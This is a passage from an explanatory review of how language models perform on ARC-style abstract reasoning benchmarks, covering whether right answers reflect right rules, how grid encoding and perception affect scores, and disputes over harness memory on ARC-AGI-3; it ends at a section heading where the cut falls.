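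Later reasoning models scored much higher on grid puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, Akyürek and colleagues list GPT-4o at 9.0% and o3 at 82.8%. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 with extended reasoning, according to ARC Prize, while mvakde notes that models without it remained in single digits. The models compared differ in training, so these scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning, but with gaps this large, reasoning doesn't seem to hurt performance on these puzzles any more.

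Zheng and colleagues' explanation may account for the change. An ordinary model that has to explain itself tends to commit to one rule, and a wrong rule then misleads it. Reasoning models can propose a rule, notice that it fails on a demonstration and try another, as program search does with code. They don't always need much reasoning to do this. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro found the answer with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

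The evidence is much thinner for invented languages and for games with hidden rules. The newest models in the two 2025 papers date from that spring, and high scores on grids don't show how today's models would do with such languages or games. A good test would run one current model on the same puzzles, first with its reasoning switched on and then with it off.

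## Whether a right answer shows that the right rule was found

Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary language models can write down a wrong rule and still give the right answer. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues think this makes scores on grid puzzles hard to interpret. They borrow a distinction from cognitive science between *performance*, what someone does on a test, and *competence*, the general ability the test is supposed to measure. A student can perform well without being competent by memorising the answers, or perform badly despite being competent by misreading the questions. Nearly all ARC evaluations report only the share of correct grids, and Mitchell's group objects to treating that share as a measure of humanlike abstraction. *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* similarly argues that evaluators should look at how a system solves a task and how well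 it copes with variations.

### Judging the rules as well as the grids

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state a rule in words along with each output grid. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 test inputs in ConceptARC, with one attempt at each. They compared the results with answers and unpublished rules from Moskvichev and colleagues' study of people.

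When the models received the grids as numbers and couldn't run code, o3 got 77.1% right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People got 73% right on their first try. Claude would have scored 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format had counted.

The team then hand-sorted the rules from the runs in which models could use Python. An intended rule matches what the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule works on all the demonstrations but relies on a different regularity. A wrong rule fails on at least one demonstration. The table shows which kinds of rules accompanied the right answers.

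| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Leaving out the human rules that the team couldn't classify raises the human figure to 9%.

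Sorting rules by hand takes some judgment. When four team members independently labelled the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. That agreement is high enough to support the large gap between o3 and people, but probably not the smaller differences between models.

The rule a model stated may also not be the one it used. The team found that the rule described the accompanying grid in more than 90% of cases, but a model could produce the grid directly and then look for a description that fits it. The rules also varied between runs. On 48 test inputs that each model tried three times, the rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the inputs. Another attempt at the same puzzle could therefore easily produce a rule in a different category.

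### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to remove the highest and lowest objects in the grid. One person wrote "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude's rule meant the same. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects from smallest to largest, ordering those of equal size by colour code, and remove the first two. o3's rule was to remove every object of the smallest size.

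A made-up version of the puzzle shows how such rules can agree on some grids but not others. The numbers in brackets are the standard ARC colour codes.

| Grid | Top | Middle | Bottom | Gemini's rule removes | o3's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2 cells, yellow (4) | 5 cells, blue (1) | 3 cells, red (2) | top and bottom | top |
| Demonstration 2 | 4 cells, blue (1) | 4 cells, orange (7) | 4 cells, green (3) | top and bottom | all three |
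| Test input | 4 cells, cyan (8) | 4 cells, red (2) | 4 cells, green (3) | middle and bottom | all three |

o3's rule already fails on the demonstrations. Gemini's rule fits both of them but gives the wrong answer for the test input, and in the real puzzle Gemini's grid was wrong too. The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of codes. If blue were 7 and orange were 1, demonstration 2 would look exactly the same, but Gemini's rule would remove the middle and bottom objects and no longer fit.

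An unintended rule can also produce the right grid by luck. In another puzzle, the solver has to pick the middle colour from a row. Claude instead took the colour with the second-lowest code among those that occurred least often. This rule correctly gives 5 for the row 2 5 8, but it also gives 5 for the row 5 2 8, where the middle colour is 2. Claude's answer was correct in the actual puzzle, and so was Gemini's, which came from a very similar rule.

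Some shortcuts are harder to catch. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This shortcut often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the one below. It would have worked on all of that puzzle's test inputs, but could fail if the top shape were a hollow frame. In puzzles about such stacks, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, the highest share for any concept.

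Some rules in the unintended category do not look like shortcuts. In a puzzle about *inside and outside*, Gemini decided which cells lay outside a shape by checking whether they connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this as a substitute for the concept, but on a grid it is close to a definition of "outside". Some of the difference between people and models may therefore be in wording. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values, perhaps because the models had received lists of numbers.

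### The same puzzles as pictures

The models did much worse when they received the puzzles as images. Without Python, none of the three got more than 7% of the grids right. With Python, o3 reached 29.2%, Claude 6.9% and Gemini 5.8%. The models often misjudged a grid's height or width, and o3 in particular used Python's image-processing tools to make up for this.

But when the tasks were given as pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 with Python stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test inputs, Gemini for 23.5% and Claude for 14.4%. Grid scores therefore understated how often the models found the rule, although they overstated it when the tasks were given as text.

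o3 did 46 points better with text than with images when scored on correct grids (75.6% against 29.2%). The gap was only about 17 points when it was scored on intended rules (57.3% against 40.0%).

The comparison with people also becomes less clear. At least 54% of people's attempts combined a right grid with the intended rule, or about 67% if the rules that the team couldn't classify were like the others. The share that found the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right, is probably higher, because nobody collected rules from people who got the grid wrong, and some of them must have understood the puzzle. So people probably found the intended rule more often than o3's 57%, but the data don't show by how much.

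The people also saw pictures, so they couldn't have noticed that blue has a lower code than orange. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use such shortcuts if they received the grids as numbers. They reply that other researchers inferred humanlike abstraction from high scores on these same number grids, and that they dispute that inference. That is a fair answer to those researchers, but it doesn't explain why the models and people differed.

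o3's results with images offer a partial check. Even there, 30% of its right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, about the same as with text. Receiving numbers in the prompt therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although o3 could have used Python to turn the images into numbers.

### Five uses of one rule

The three models in that study date from 2025, and the team didn't run them at their highest reasoning settings. In September 2026, Beger and colleagues tested newer models with PotARCin. Its name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", Marina Mancoridis and colleagues' term for cases where a model answers test questions about a concept correctly but fails closely related questions that a person who understood the concept could answer. PotARCin takes the demonstrations of an ARC puzzle and asks the model to use the rule in five ways:

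- write a Python program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to an input that would produce it

Some of these uses require less understanding than others. In the puzzle where groups of fewer than three grey cells turn green, a model can work backwards by turning all the green cells grey, without knowing how the size of a group matters. It can also make up a valid pair in which one grey cell turns green. The team noticed that models often chose the simplest valid examples when they had to make up pairs or work backwards. Writing the program is a stricter test because the program has to work on hundreds of examples.

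The table shows results on ARC-AGI-1's 400 public training puzzles. The "independent" column is the product of the model's scores on the five uses. It is the share of puzzles on which the model would pass all five if passing one did not make it more likely to pass another.

| Model | Standard answer | Lowest score on one use | All five, if independent | All five, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 75.9% | 40.0% | 58.2% |
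| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 30.2% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 34.0% | 46.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 42.4% | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 63.5% | 20.1% | 38.6% |

When all five uses must succeed, scores fall by 25 (Kimi) to 52 (MiniMax) points from the standard score. The ranking also changes, since Kimi had the lowest standard score but did about as well as Claude on the stricter one.

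Part of the drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A model with an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each use would succeed at all five only 59% of the time, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If a model instead passed every use when it had a puzzle's whole rule and failed every use when it didn't, its score for all five would equal its score on each single use. The actual results lie between these extremes, so on many puzzles the models evidently could use the rule in some ways but not others, or they passed and failed partly by chance.

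The team tried to separate these explanations with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses. When they tested each use once more, at least one failed in 25.5% of trials. When they tested a single use five times, at least one attempt failed in 20.2% of trials. The difference is statistically significant, and they take it as a reason to test several uses. But repeating one kind of question would have produced most of the failures, and the two figures are almost the same (15.0% and 14.4%) when the task of making up a pair is excluded. The results are therefore better evidence that the model was unreliable than that it had learned a rule it could use in only one way.

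Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer in another use was wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer 21.1% of the time on the public puzzles. This figure is low almost by definition, because a correct program will usually disagree with a wrong answer.

A more informative measure is how often a model with a correct program gave a wrong answer elsewhere. The following error rates come from pooling the team's counts for the five models.

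| Use | Public puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a pair | 7% | 19% |
| Making up a pair | 16% | 40% |
| Working backwards | 10% | 30% |

These error rates are substantial, especially on the new puzzles. But each use was in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its own program and had to infer the rule again from the demonstrations. A person who has worked out a rule can usually remember it for the next question. A fairer test of whether the model contradicts itself would ask for all five uses in one conversation.

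The team mostly used low reasoning settings to keep costs down, which probably lowered the scores. When they turned off Claude's reasoning, its score for all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. They didn't run the models at high settings, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

On the team's 50 new handwritten puzzles (P-ARC), the models' standard scores ranged from 17% for Kimi to 64% for Claude. But no model succeeded at all five uses on more than 8% of the puzzles, and MiniMax did so on only 1%. Writing the program was the hardest use for every model, with scores between 6% and 25%. Most of the faulty programs ran but produced wrong grids, so the models struggled mainly with the rule, not the programming language.

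Those figures have no human equivalent, because nobody measured how often people could do all five things. Many people who can solve a grid puzzle couldn't write a Python program for it, so a comparison with people would need a different version of the programming task.

Another problem with judging pairs is that a pair that breaks the author's rule may follow a different rule that also fits the demonstrations. The models had most trouble with wrong pairs that people had made, accepting between 47% and 71% of them on the new puzzles. Some of these pairs came from people's failed attempts to solve the puzzle, and a few may have followed a reasonable alternative rule.

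### Answering from nearby examples

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) suggest in *MIRAGE* that when a model gives the right answer without the right rule, it starts from a similar example and adjusts it. One of their rules turns a list [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3,4,7] becomes [11,11,7]. A model that has seen [3,3,7] become [10,10,7] can get this answer without working out the whole rule. The middle number is one higher in the new list, so the model can add one to each of the first two numbers in the old output.

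The team tested models from 2023 and 2024 on stating rules and on answering new cases. With five demonstrations of three-number lists, Claude 3.5 answered 79% of new cases correctly but stated only 44% of the rules correctly. GPT-4o answered 68% of new cases correctly and stated 41% of the rules correctly.

They then chose examples by how close each was to the test input. An example counted as near if every number in it differed by at most one from the number in the same position in the test input, and far if every number differed by more than one. On five-number lists, GPT-4o answered 84% of cases correctly with near examples, 66% with randomly chosen ones and 49% with far ones. When the model answered correctly with near examples, it also did well on other inputs close to the test input, but less well on inputs farther away.

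Similarity clearly helped, but GPT-4o still got almost half the answers right with only far examples. Near examples may also make the rule itself easier to find. If two inputs differ in only one number, comparing their outputs shows what that number does.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that the models used more than the closest demonstration. The team gave GPT-4o three demonstrations and changed one at random so that it broke the rule. Accuracy on new cases fell from 66% to 15%, a drop of more than three-quarters. If the model had relied only on the closest demonstration, accuracy should have fallen by roughly a third, because the changed demonstration would have been the closest one about a third of the time.

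A model may also fail to state the author's rule because several rules fit the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues ruled out this explanation in a task where each case has seven or eight attributes, each rated low, medium or high, and a hidden rule decides whether the answer is yes or no. For example, the answer might be yes whenever the first attribute is high and the fourth is low or medium. The models received 100 or 200 labelled cases, enough to eliminate every other rule of the permitted kinds.

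Four older open models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, predicted between 67% and 83% of new cases correctly. The rules they stated gave the right answer for only 50% to 63% of new cases, and guessing would get 50%. The models never listed exactly the attributes that mattered, and usually listed nearly every attribute in the data.

So ambiguity can't explain these wrong rules. But the models' predictions were also far from perfect, whereas a solver that knew the rule and applied it carefully would get nearly every case right. The models were mediocre at predicting and even worse at stating the rules, so the experiment doesn't show that they had mastered rules they couldn't state.

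Training can close the gap between predicting cases and stating rules. Liu and colleagues trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to do both. The share of rules it recovered rose from zero to 97%, and its prediction accuracy rose from 64% to 98%. It did almost as well on rules that combined attributes in ways it hadn't seen in training. When they trained the model only to state rules, it still recovered 96% of them, but its predictions fell to chance. Correct answers and correctly stated rules therefore don't guarantee each other.

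More recent work suggests that finding the right rule and giving the right answer usually go together. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that models which infer more accurate rules from images also give more accurate answers. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which uses text games with hidden rules, models that described the rules better also tended to play more efficiently. The correlation was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people, so playing well seems to be a better sign that a person can state the rules than that a model can.

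### Whether an unintended rule is an error

A rule that fits every demonstration is arguably not a mistake, since demonstrations never determine a single rule. Beger and colleagues in Mitchell's group partly agree and don't call such rules incorrect, but they object that these rules don't show the humanlike abstraction the test is meant to measure.

The counts below, calculated from their published percentages for text grids with Python, show what happens when models apply these rules to the test input.

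| Model | Right grids with an intended rule | Right grids with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

For o3 and Gemini, an unintended rule led to the wrong grid almost half the time, while an intended rule almost always led to the right one. Claude's figures are lower partly because of its formatting errors. These results show that a solver with an unintended rule can't count on getting the expected answer. They don't prove that the unintended rules were worse, because a grid counts as right only if it matches the one the intended rule produces.

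Scores could also be made more informative by requiring right answers on several test inputs per puzzle. When o3 got one test input right, there was a 73% chance that it had stated the intended rule. Suppose o3 kept the same rule for three test inputs, and its chances of success on each were independent and equal to those in the table. If it got all three right, the chance that it had the intended rule would be about 90%. In practice the gain would be smaller for shortcuts that work on every test input in a puzzle, like Claude's rule about overlapping shapes. Requiring several right answers also penalises slips, as it may have done for Qwen3.5-27B on ConceptARC-100.

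Changing the colour codes can expose a fault in a rule based on them, without appealing to the puzzle author's intentions. The codes are arbitrary, so a solver that uses their order can give two different answers to the same picture when the codes change. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ? and ran GPT-5.2 twice on each set of puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, its accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% with digits to 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2's, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 16.8% and 13.5%.

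They conclude that the model had become too dependent on the usual digits. The drop is large, but the model kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 accuracy, so most of those right answers didn't depend on the usual digits. Strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Shuffling the digits would be a cleaner test because it wouldn't introduce unfamiliar symbols.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* tests whether many wrong answers come from rules that fit every demonstration, as one might expect if unintended rules were simply reasonable alternatives. To find programs that could have produced a solver's wrong grid, a language model makes small changes to a correct program for the puzzle, and a computer keeps the versions that reproduce that grid. It then runs those versions on the demonstrations.

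The method found programs for about half of people's wrong answers. Of the wrong answers it could explain, only 1.7% came from rules that fit all the demonstrations, and 20.9% came from rules that fit only some. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the odd one out red and the other shapes blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two demonstrations but not the third. So people take shortcuts too, and they often seem to stop checking before the last demonstration.

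Models' wrong answers came somewhat more often from rules that fit all the examples, in 3.0% of wrong answers for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort and 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B. These figures suggest that few wrong answers can be defended on the grounds that their rule also fits the examples.

In the ConceptARC study, by contrast, 52% of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fit all the demonstrations, as did 25% of Gemini's and 21% of Claude's. The difference probably comes partly from the methods. The other study made small changes to a correct program, which are unlikely to produce a rule as different from the intended one as Gemini's sorting by size and colour code, and this method left about half of the wrong answers unexplained. The two studies also used different models and puzzles.

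o3's score on ConceptARC therefore depends heavily on what counts as success. In the same run with text and Python, it stated the intended rule for 57% of the test inputs, produced the expected grid for 76%, and found some rule that fit all the demonstrations for 86%.

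## Whether failures come from reasoning or from the test conditions

o3 drew far fewer correct grids on ConceptARC when it received the puzzles as pictures, although the rules hadn't changed. Some researchers think that many failures once blamed on poor reasoning had causes like this one. In their view, the models received puzzles in a form that was hard to read, or had to play games without remembering what they had been thinking a move earlier. One way to test this is to change the conditions and see whether the failure goes away. This works only if the change doesn't also give away part of the answer.

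### How a grid becomes a line of digits

Because a language model reads a grid row by row, cells that touch vertically end up a whole row apart in the text. A horizontal and a vertical bar of three green cells therefore look very different:

```
Horizontal bar          Vertical bar
0 0 0 0 0               0 0 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 0               0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0               0 0 3 0 0

000000333000000         003000030000300
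```

The horizontal bar's digits stay together, but the vertical bar's three digits are separated, each five places from the next. In a grid three cells wide and five high, the same 15 digits would show three green cells that don't touch. Only the line breaks or brackets between rows distinguish the two grids.

Simple rules also get harder to spot when a grid is written as text. If a rule moves an object down by one cell, the object's digits move five places in the text when the grid is five cells wide and nine places when it is nine cells wide, so two demonstrations of the same movement can look like different rules.

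*LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 50 easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARGA, a search program with only 15 operations, could already solve all of them. GPT-4 solved at most 13, and small changes in the text greatly affected its score. Without worked solutions to other puzzles in the prompt, it solved 5 when the digits ran together and 11 when a vertical bar separated them.

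The team then took puzzles with clearly horizontal or vertical objects and rotated them by 90 degrees. GPT-4 did much worse when the objects were vertical. This is good evidence that the encoding caused some of the failures, because rotating a puzzle adds no hints and leaves the rule the same for anyone looking at the picture.

1D-ARC is a set of puzzles whose grids have only one row, so every object stays in one piece when the grid is written as text. GPT-4 did better on these than on two-dimensional puzzles but still made many mistakes. The encoding therefore wasn't the only cause of its mistakes, and some of the improvement may have come from the puzzles being simpler.

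The largest gain came from using ARGA to describe each grid as a set of objects. GPT-4 then solved 23 of the 50 puzzles, and nearly all the puzzles in many 1D-ARC categories. But ARGA had already solved all 50, so its way of dividing grids into objects necessarily suited their rules. Deciding whether two cells that touch at a corner belong together, or whether a two-coloured shape is one object or two, can be part of finding the rule. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the full set of 400 training puzzles, so the choice of these 50 probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

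The plain score also overstated what GPT-4 could do. Only three of its 13 right answers came with correct reasoning.

Reading puzzles as digits is no longer much of an obstacle for the strongest models. ARC Prize sends them static puzzles as arrays of integers, and its *Results* lists several models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and one at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores don't show why the older models failed, since newer ones may have become better at reading grids, finding rules, or both.

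### Treating the puzzle as a picture

VARC, the small network that did well on ConceptARC-100 when it had 24 demonstrations per puzzle, reads the grid as a picture and never turns it into a line of digits. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) built it from a standard image-processing network, which takes in one picture and produces another.

VARC first enlarges the grid by a whole-number factor and places it at a random position on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels. It then cuts the canvas into patches of two by two pixels. Half of the numbers encoding a patch's position represent its column and half its row, so the network can find the patch below as easily as the patch to the right. With ten colours, a patch can look 10,000 ways, compared with ten for a single cell. The team thinks this variety discourages memorising.

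The random enlargement and placement train the network to apply a rule regardless of where an object is or how large the picture is. But the network then can't rely on counting pixels. When a grid's width and height are doubled, a pair of cells covers eight pixels, and the network has to recognise it as the same pair.

VARC trained on the 400 public training puzzles, with 1,000 extra examples of each from RE-ARC. For each new puzzle, it did about 70 seconds of test-time training, then took a vote among its answers for 510 views of the test input. It solved 54.5% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, about ten points more than TRM. Several such networks together reached 60.4%, almost exactly the average online worker's score. *RoSeViT* (Liu and Shang, 2026) raised the two scores to 56.6% and 62.6% by separating the part of the network that represents the rule from the part that represents the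 grid.

Hu, Cy and colleagues found that the visual assumptions were important to VARC's success. Chollet calls such assumptions priors, and people have them too, from a lifetime of looking at things. VARC shows how far a solver can get with these priors and no language. It is weaker evidence about why language models failed, because it also differs from them in almost every other way.

### Misreading the picture or missing the rule

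A more direct approach is to test perception and reasoning separately in the same model. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that people also struggle with a grid puzzle when they see it as rows of digits. They suggest that ARC seems easy to people because it suits human eyesight, and that models given pictures fail mainly because they misread them.

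The test has two stages. First, a model describes each picture in words without seeing the others, so the description can't reveal what the demonstrations have in common. Then a model receives the pictures with their descriptions and solves the puzzle. The three puzzle sets were Mini-ARC (small grids), Bongard-LOGO (line drawings in the style of Bongard's problems) and ACRE.

The same model did significantly better when it first wrote descriptions and then solved the puzzles than when it worked in a single stage. When a stronger model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one solved the puzzles, they did nearly as well as the stronger model alone. This is hard to explain if the two models differed mainly in their ability to find rules.

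The team also read the models' reasoning and sorted each failure by the first step that went wrong: seeing the demonstrations, finding the rule, seeing the test input or applying the rule. About 80% of the failures began with a misread picture, and most of the gain from the two-stage method came from fewer such errors.

The 80% figure can mislead because it counts only the first error in each puzzle and leaves out later ones. Suppose a model misreads 60 of 100 puzzles and fails on 15 of the 40 it reads correctly. Misreading accounts for 60 of its 75 failures, or 80%, but the model still fails on more than a third of the puzzles it reads correctly.

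The descriptions may have helped the model find the rules as well as see the pictures. The team told the model to pay attention to things people notice, such as objects, shapes and colours, and this narrows down the rules worth considering, even though each description covers only one picture. ARC Prize tests models on arrays of integers, so the results mostly concern tests that use pictures. For those tests, a low score is poor evidence that a model can't find rules.

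### Games without instructions

The argument about test conditions grew much sharper after ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In the format described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and takes one action each turn. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. The prompt contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning.

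A solver has to produce its own examples of how the game works by acting and observing the results. In one public game, ls20, stepping on a switch changes an icon in a distant part of the screen, and the player has to notice this and work out what it means. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". Ten people try each game, and ARC Prize keeps it only if at least two of them finish every level.

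The score depends on how few actions the model takes. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the level's score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

The human figure $h$ is the middle-ranked result among people who finished the level (the third-best of five, for example). Thinking and running code don't count as actions. Level 1 is weighted once, level 2 twice and so on, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished.

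Take a game with five levels, each of which people finish in 10 actions. A model that takes 10, 10 and 20 actions on the first three levels and then gets stuck has level scores of 1, 1, 0.25, 0 and 0. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = 25\%,$$

although it finished three levels out of five.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a human. A level finished at that limit scores about 4%, so a model that finished every level within the limit would score at least about 4% overall. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it was mostly getting stuck, not just playing slowly. ARC Prize considers the cutoff's effect negligible because such slow play earns almost nothing, but a model that runs out of actions on one level also never reaches the later ones, which are worth more.

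OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of people's games that the average human tester scored 48%, which would put a score of 100% well above typical human performance.

### Whether models can see the games

Models in the official test receive each frame as text, so the encoding problem returns on a larger scale. A frame has 4,096 cells, and vertically adjacent cells are 64 places apart in the text.

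Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that perception limits scores on ARC-AGI-3 more than planning does. Banwait had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of ls20, which takes people about 10 actions, with four kinds of input:

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| The frame as digits | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12–24 |
| A picture and a description of its parts | 12 |
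| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

Under the scoring formula, the picture alone would raise the level's score from zero to between 17% and 69%. However, Banwait ran only one trial, on one easy level.

In a second experiment, the model failed a harder level of ls20 when given only screenshots. It finished the level in six actions after reading a briefing on what each object was, how the game worked and how the parts depended on one another. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and had only misperceived the scene. However, the briefing contained the rules of the game, so it removed the need to infer them as well as any difficulty in perceiving the scene. The experiment shows that the model could use the rules once it had them.

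Banwait's own agent, Sarbloh, also shows that a solver can see everything correctly and still not know what the objects are for. It uses ordinary code to find objects, enclosures and symmetries, and it reconstructed every cell correctly on 23 games that Banwait had set aside. When it guessed the objects' purposes from a single frame, it was right only 6% to 50% of the time. A player has to act to find out whether a coloured square is a goal, a trap or decoration.

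ARC Prize disagrees, arguing that neither perception nor the text format holds models back. Its main evidence is a version of the game TR87, on which Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. But that harness lets the model run Python on its record of past frames, so the model may have used code to pick out objects. The result shows that the text contains enough information to win, but not that models read it well unaided.

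The entrants in the 2026 competition also disagreed about how much help to give. The Duck, an agent by Tufa Labs that won the first of two interim prizes, chose between a picture, a text grid and a tool for isolating regions as needed. According to ARC Prize, its makers attributed its success to better underlying models and the ability to use pictures, and found that hand-made tools made the model worse. Sarbloh relies on such tools and scored 16.53% on the hidden games, compared with the Duck's 1.21%. But the two agents used different models, so the tools may not explain the difference. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the final competition with 72.56%.

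### What a model may remember

The longest dispute about ARC-AGI-3 has been over memory. ARC Prize's standard harness carries the model's written replies from one turn to the next, so a model can leave itself notes, but it doesn't carry over the private reasoning the model produces before each reply. In the version OpenAI examined in July 2026, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that limit holds only about 42 frames. People need about 50 actions for one level of the public game vc33, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

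ARC Prize later added a second harness, the *provider adapter*, which uses memory features that AI companies build into their own services. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations through *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary instead of deleting it.

Suppose that on move 12 a model works out that a key moves a block only while a switch is on, and plans its next four moves. If it replies only "press left", then under the standard harness it has to work out both the rule and the plan again on move 13. With the adapter, it still has both. If the model writes the rule into its reply, it can avoid this problem under either harness, at least until the harness deletes that message.

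### From 7.8% to 100%

In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and blamed the models' reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the team wrote a winning strategy for each game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. The analysis found three systematic patterns of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. But the models played every game under the test's own conditions, so the analysis couldn't show whether they would have made the same errors with a better memory.

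In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.16% later that month. Sol's score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers read some of the game logs and noticed that Sol spent a long time on each move and seemed to start from scratch every time.

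They then ran Sol on the public games through OpenAI's own interface, with two settings changed so that it kept its reasoning and used compaction. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's offered. If it had, the common setup didn't treat the companies equally. But the claim that Sol beat Opus 5 is still doubtful, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones.

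By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the new model's scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning helped much more under the standard harness than with the adapter, where it made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. Extra effort probably helps under the standard harness because the model lacks its earlier reasoning and has to work the game out again on every move. The adapter runs were also cheaper, with the 99.9% run costing about $19,000, compared with $26,000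 for the best run under the standard harness.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. Under the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That improvement is still very large, and access to earlier reasoning can't explain it, because the standard harness discards that reasoning.

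The latest models show the same pattern. The adapter figures below come from ARC Prize's table of results, and the standard figures come from Faisal's report on the December announcement.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

ARC Prize's table lists one score per model but not the harness used. Faisal attributes the GPT and Gemini scores to the adapter, and Fable's probably came from it too, since its score under the standard harness was lower. The three models score within three points of one another with the adapter, but their scores span 31 points under the standard harness, where Fable leads.

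### Whether memory is part of the ability

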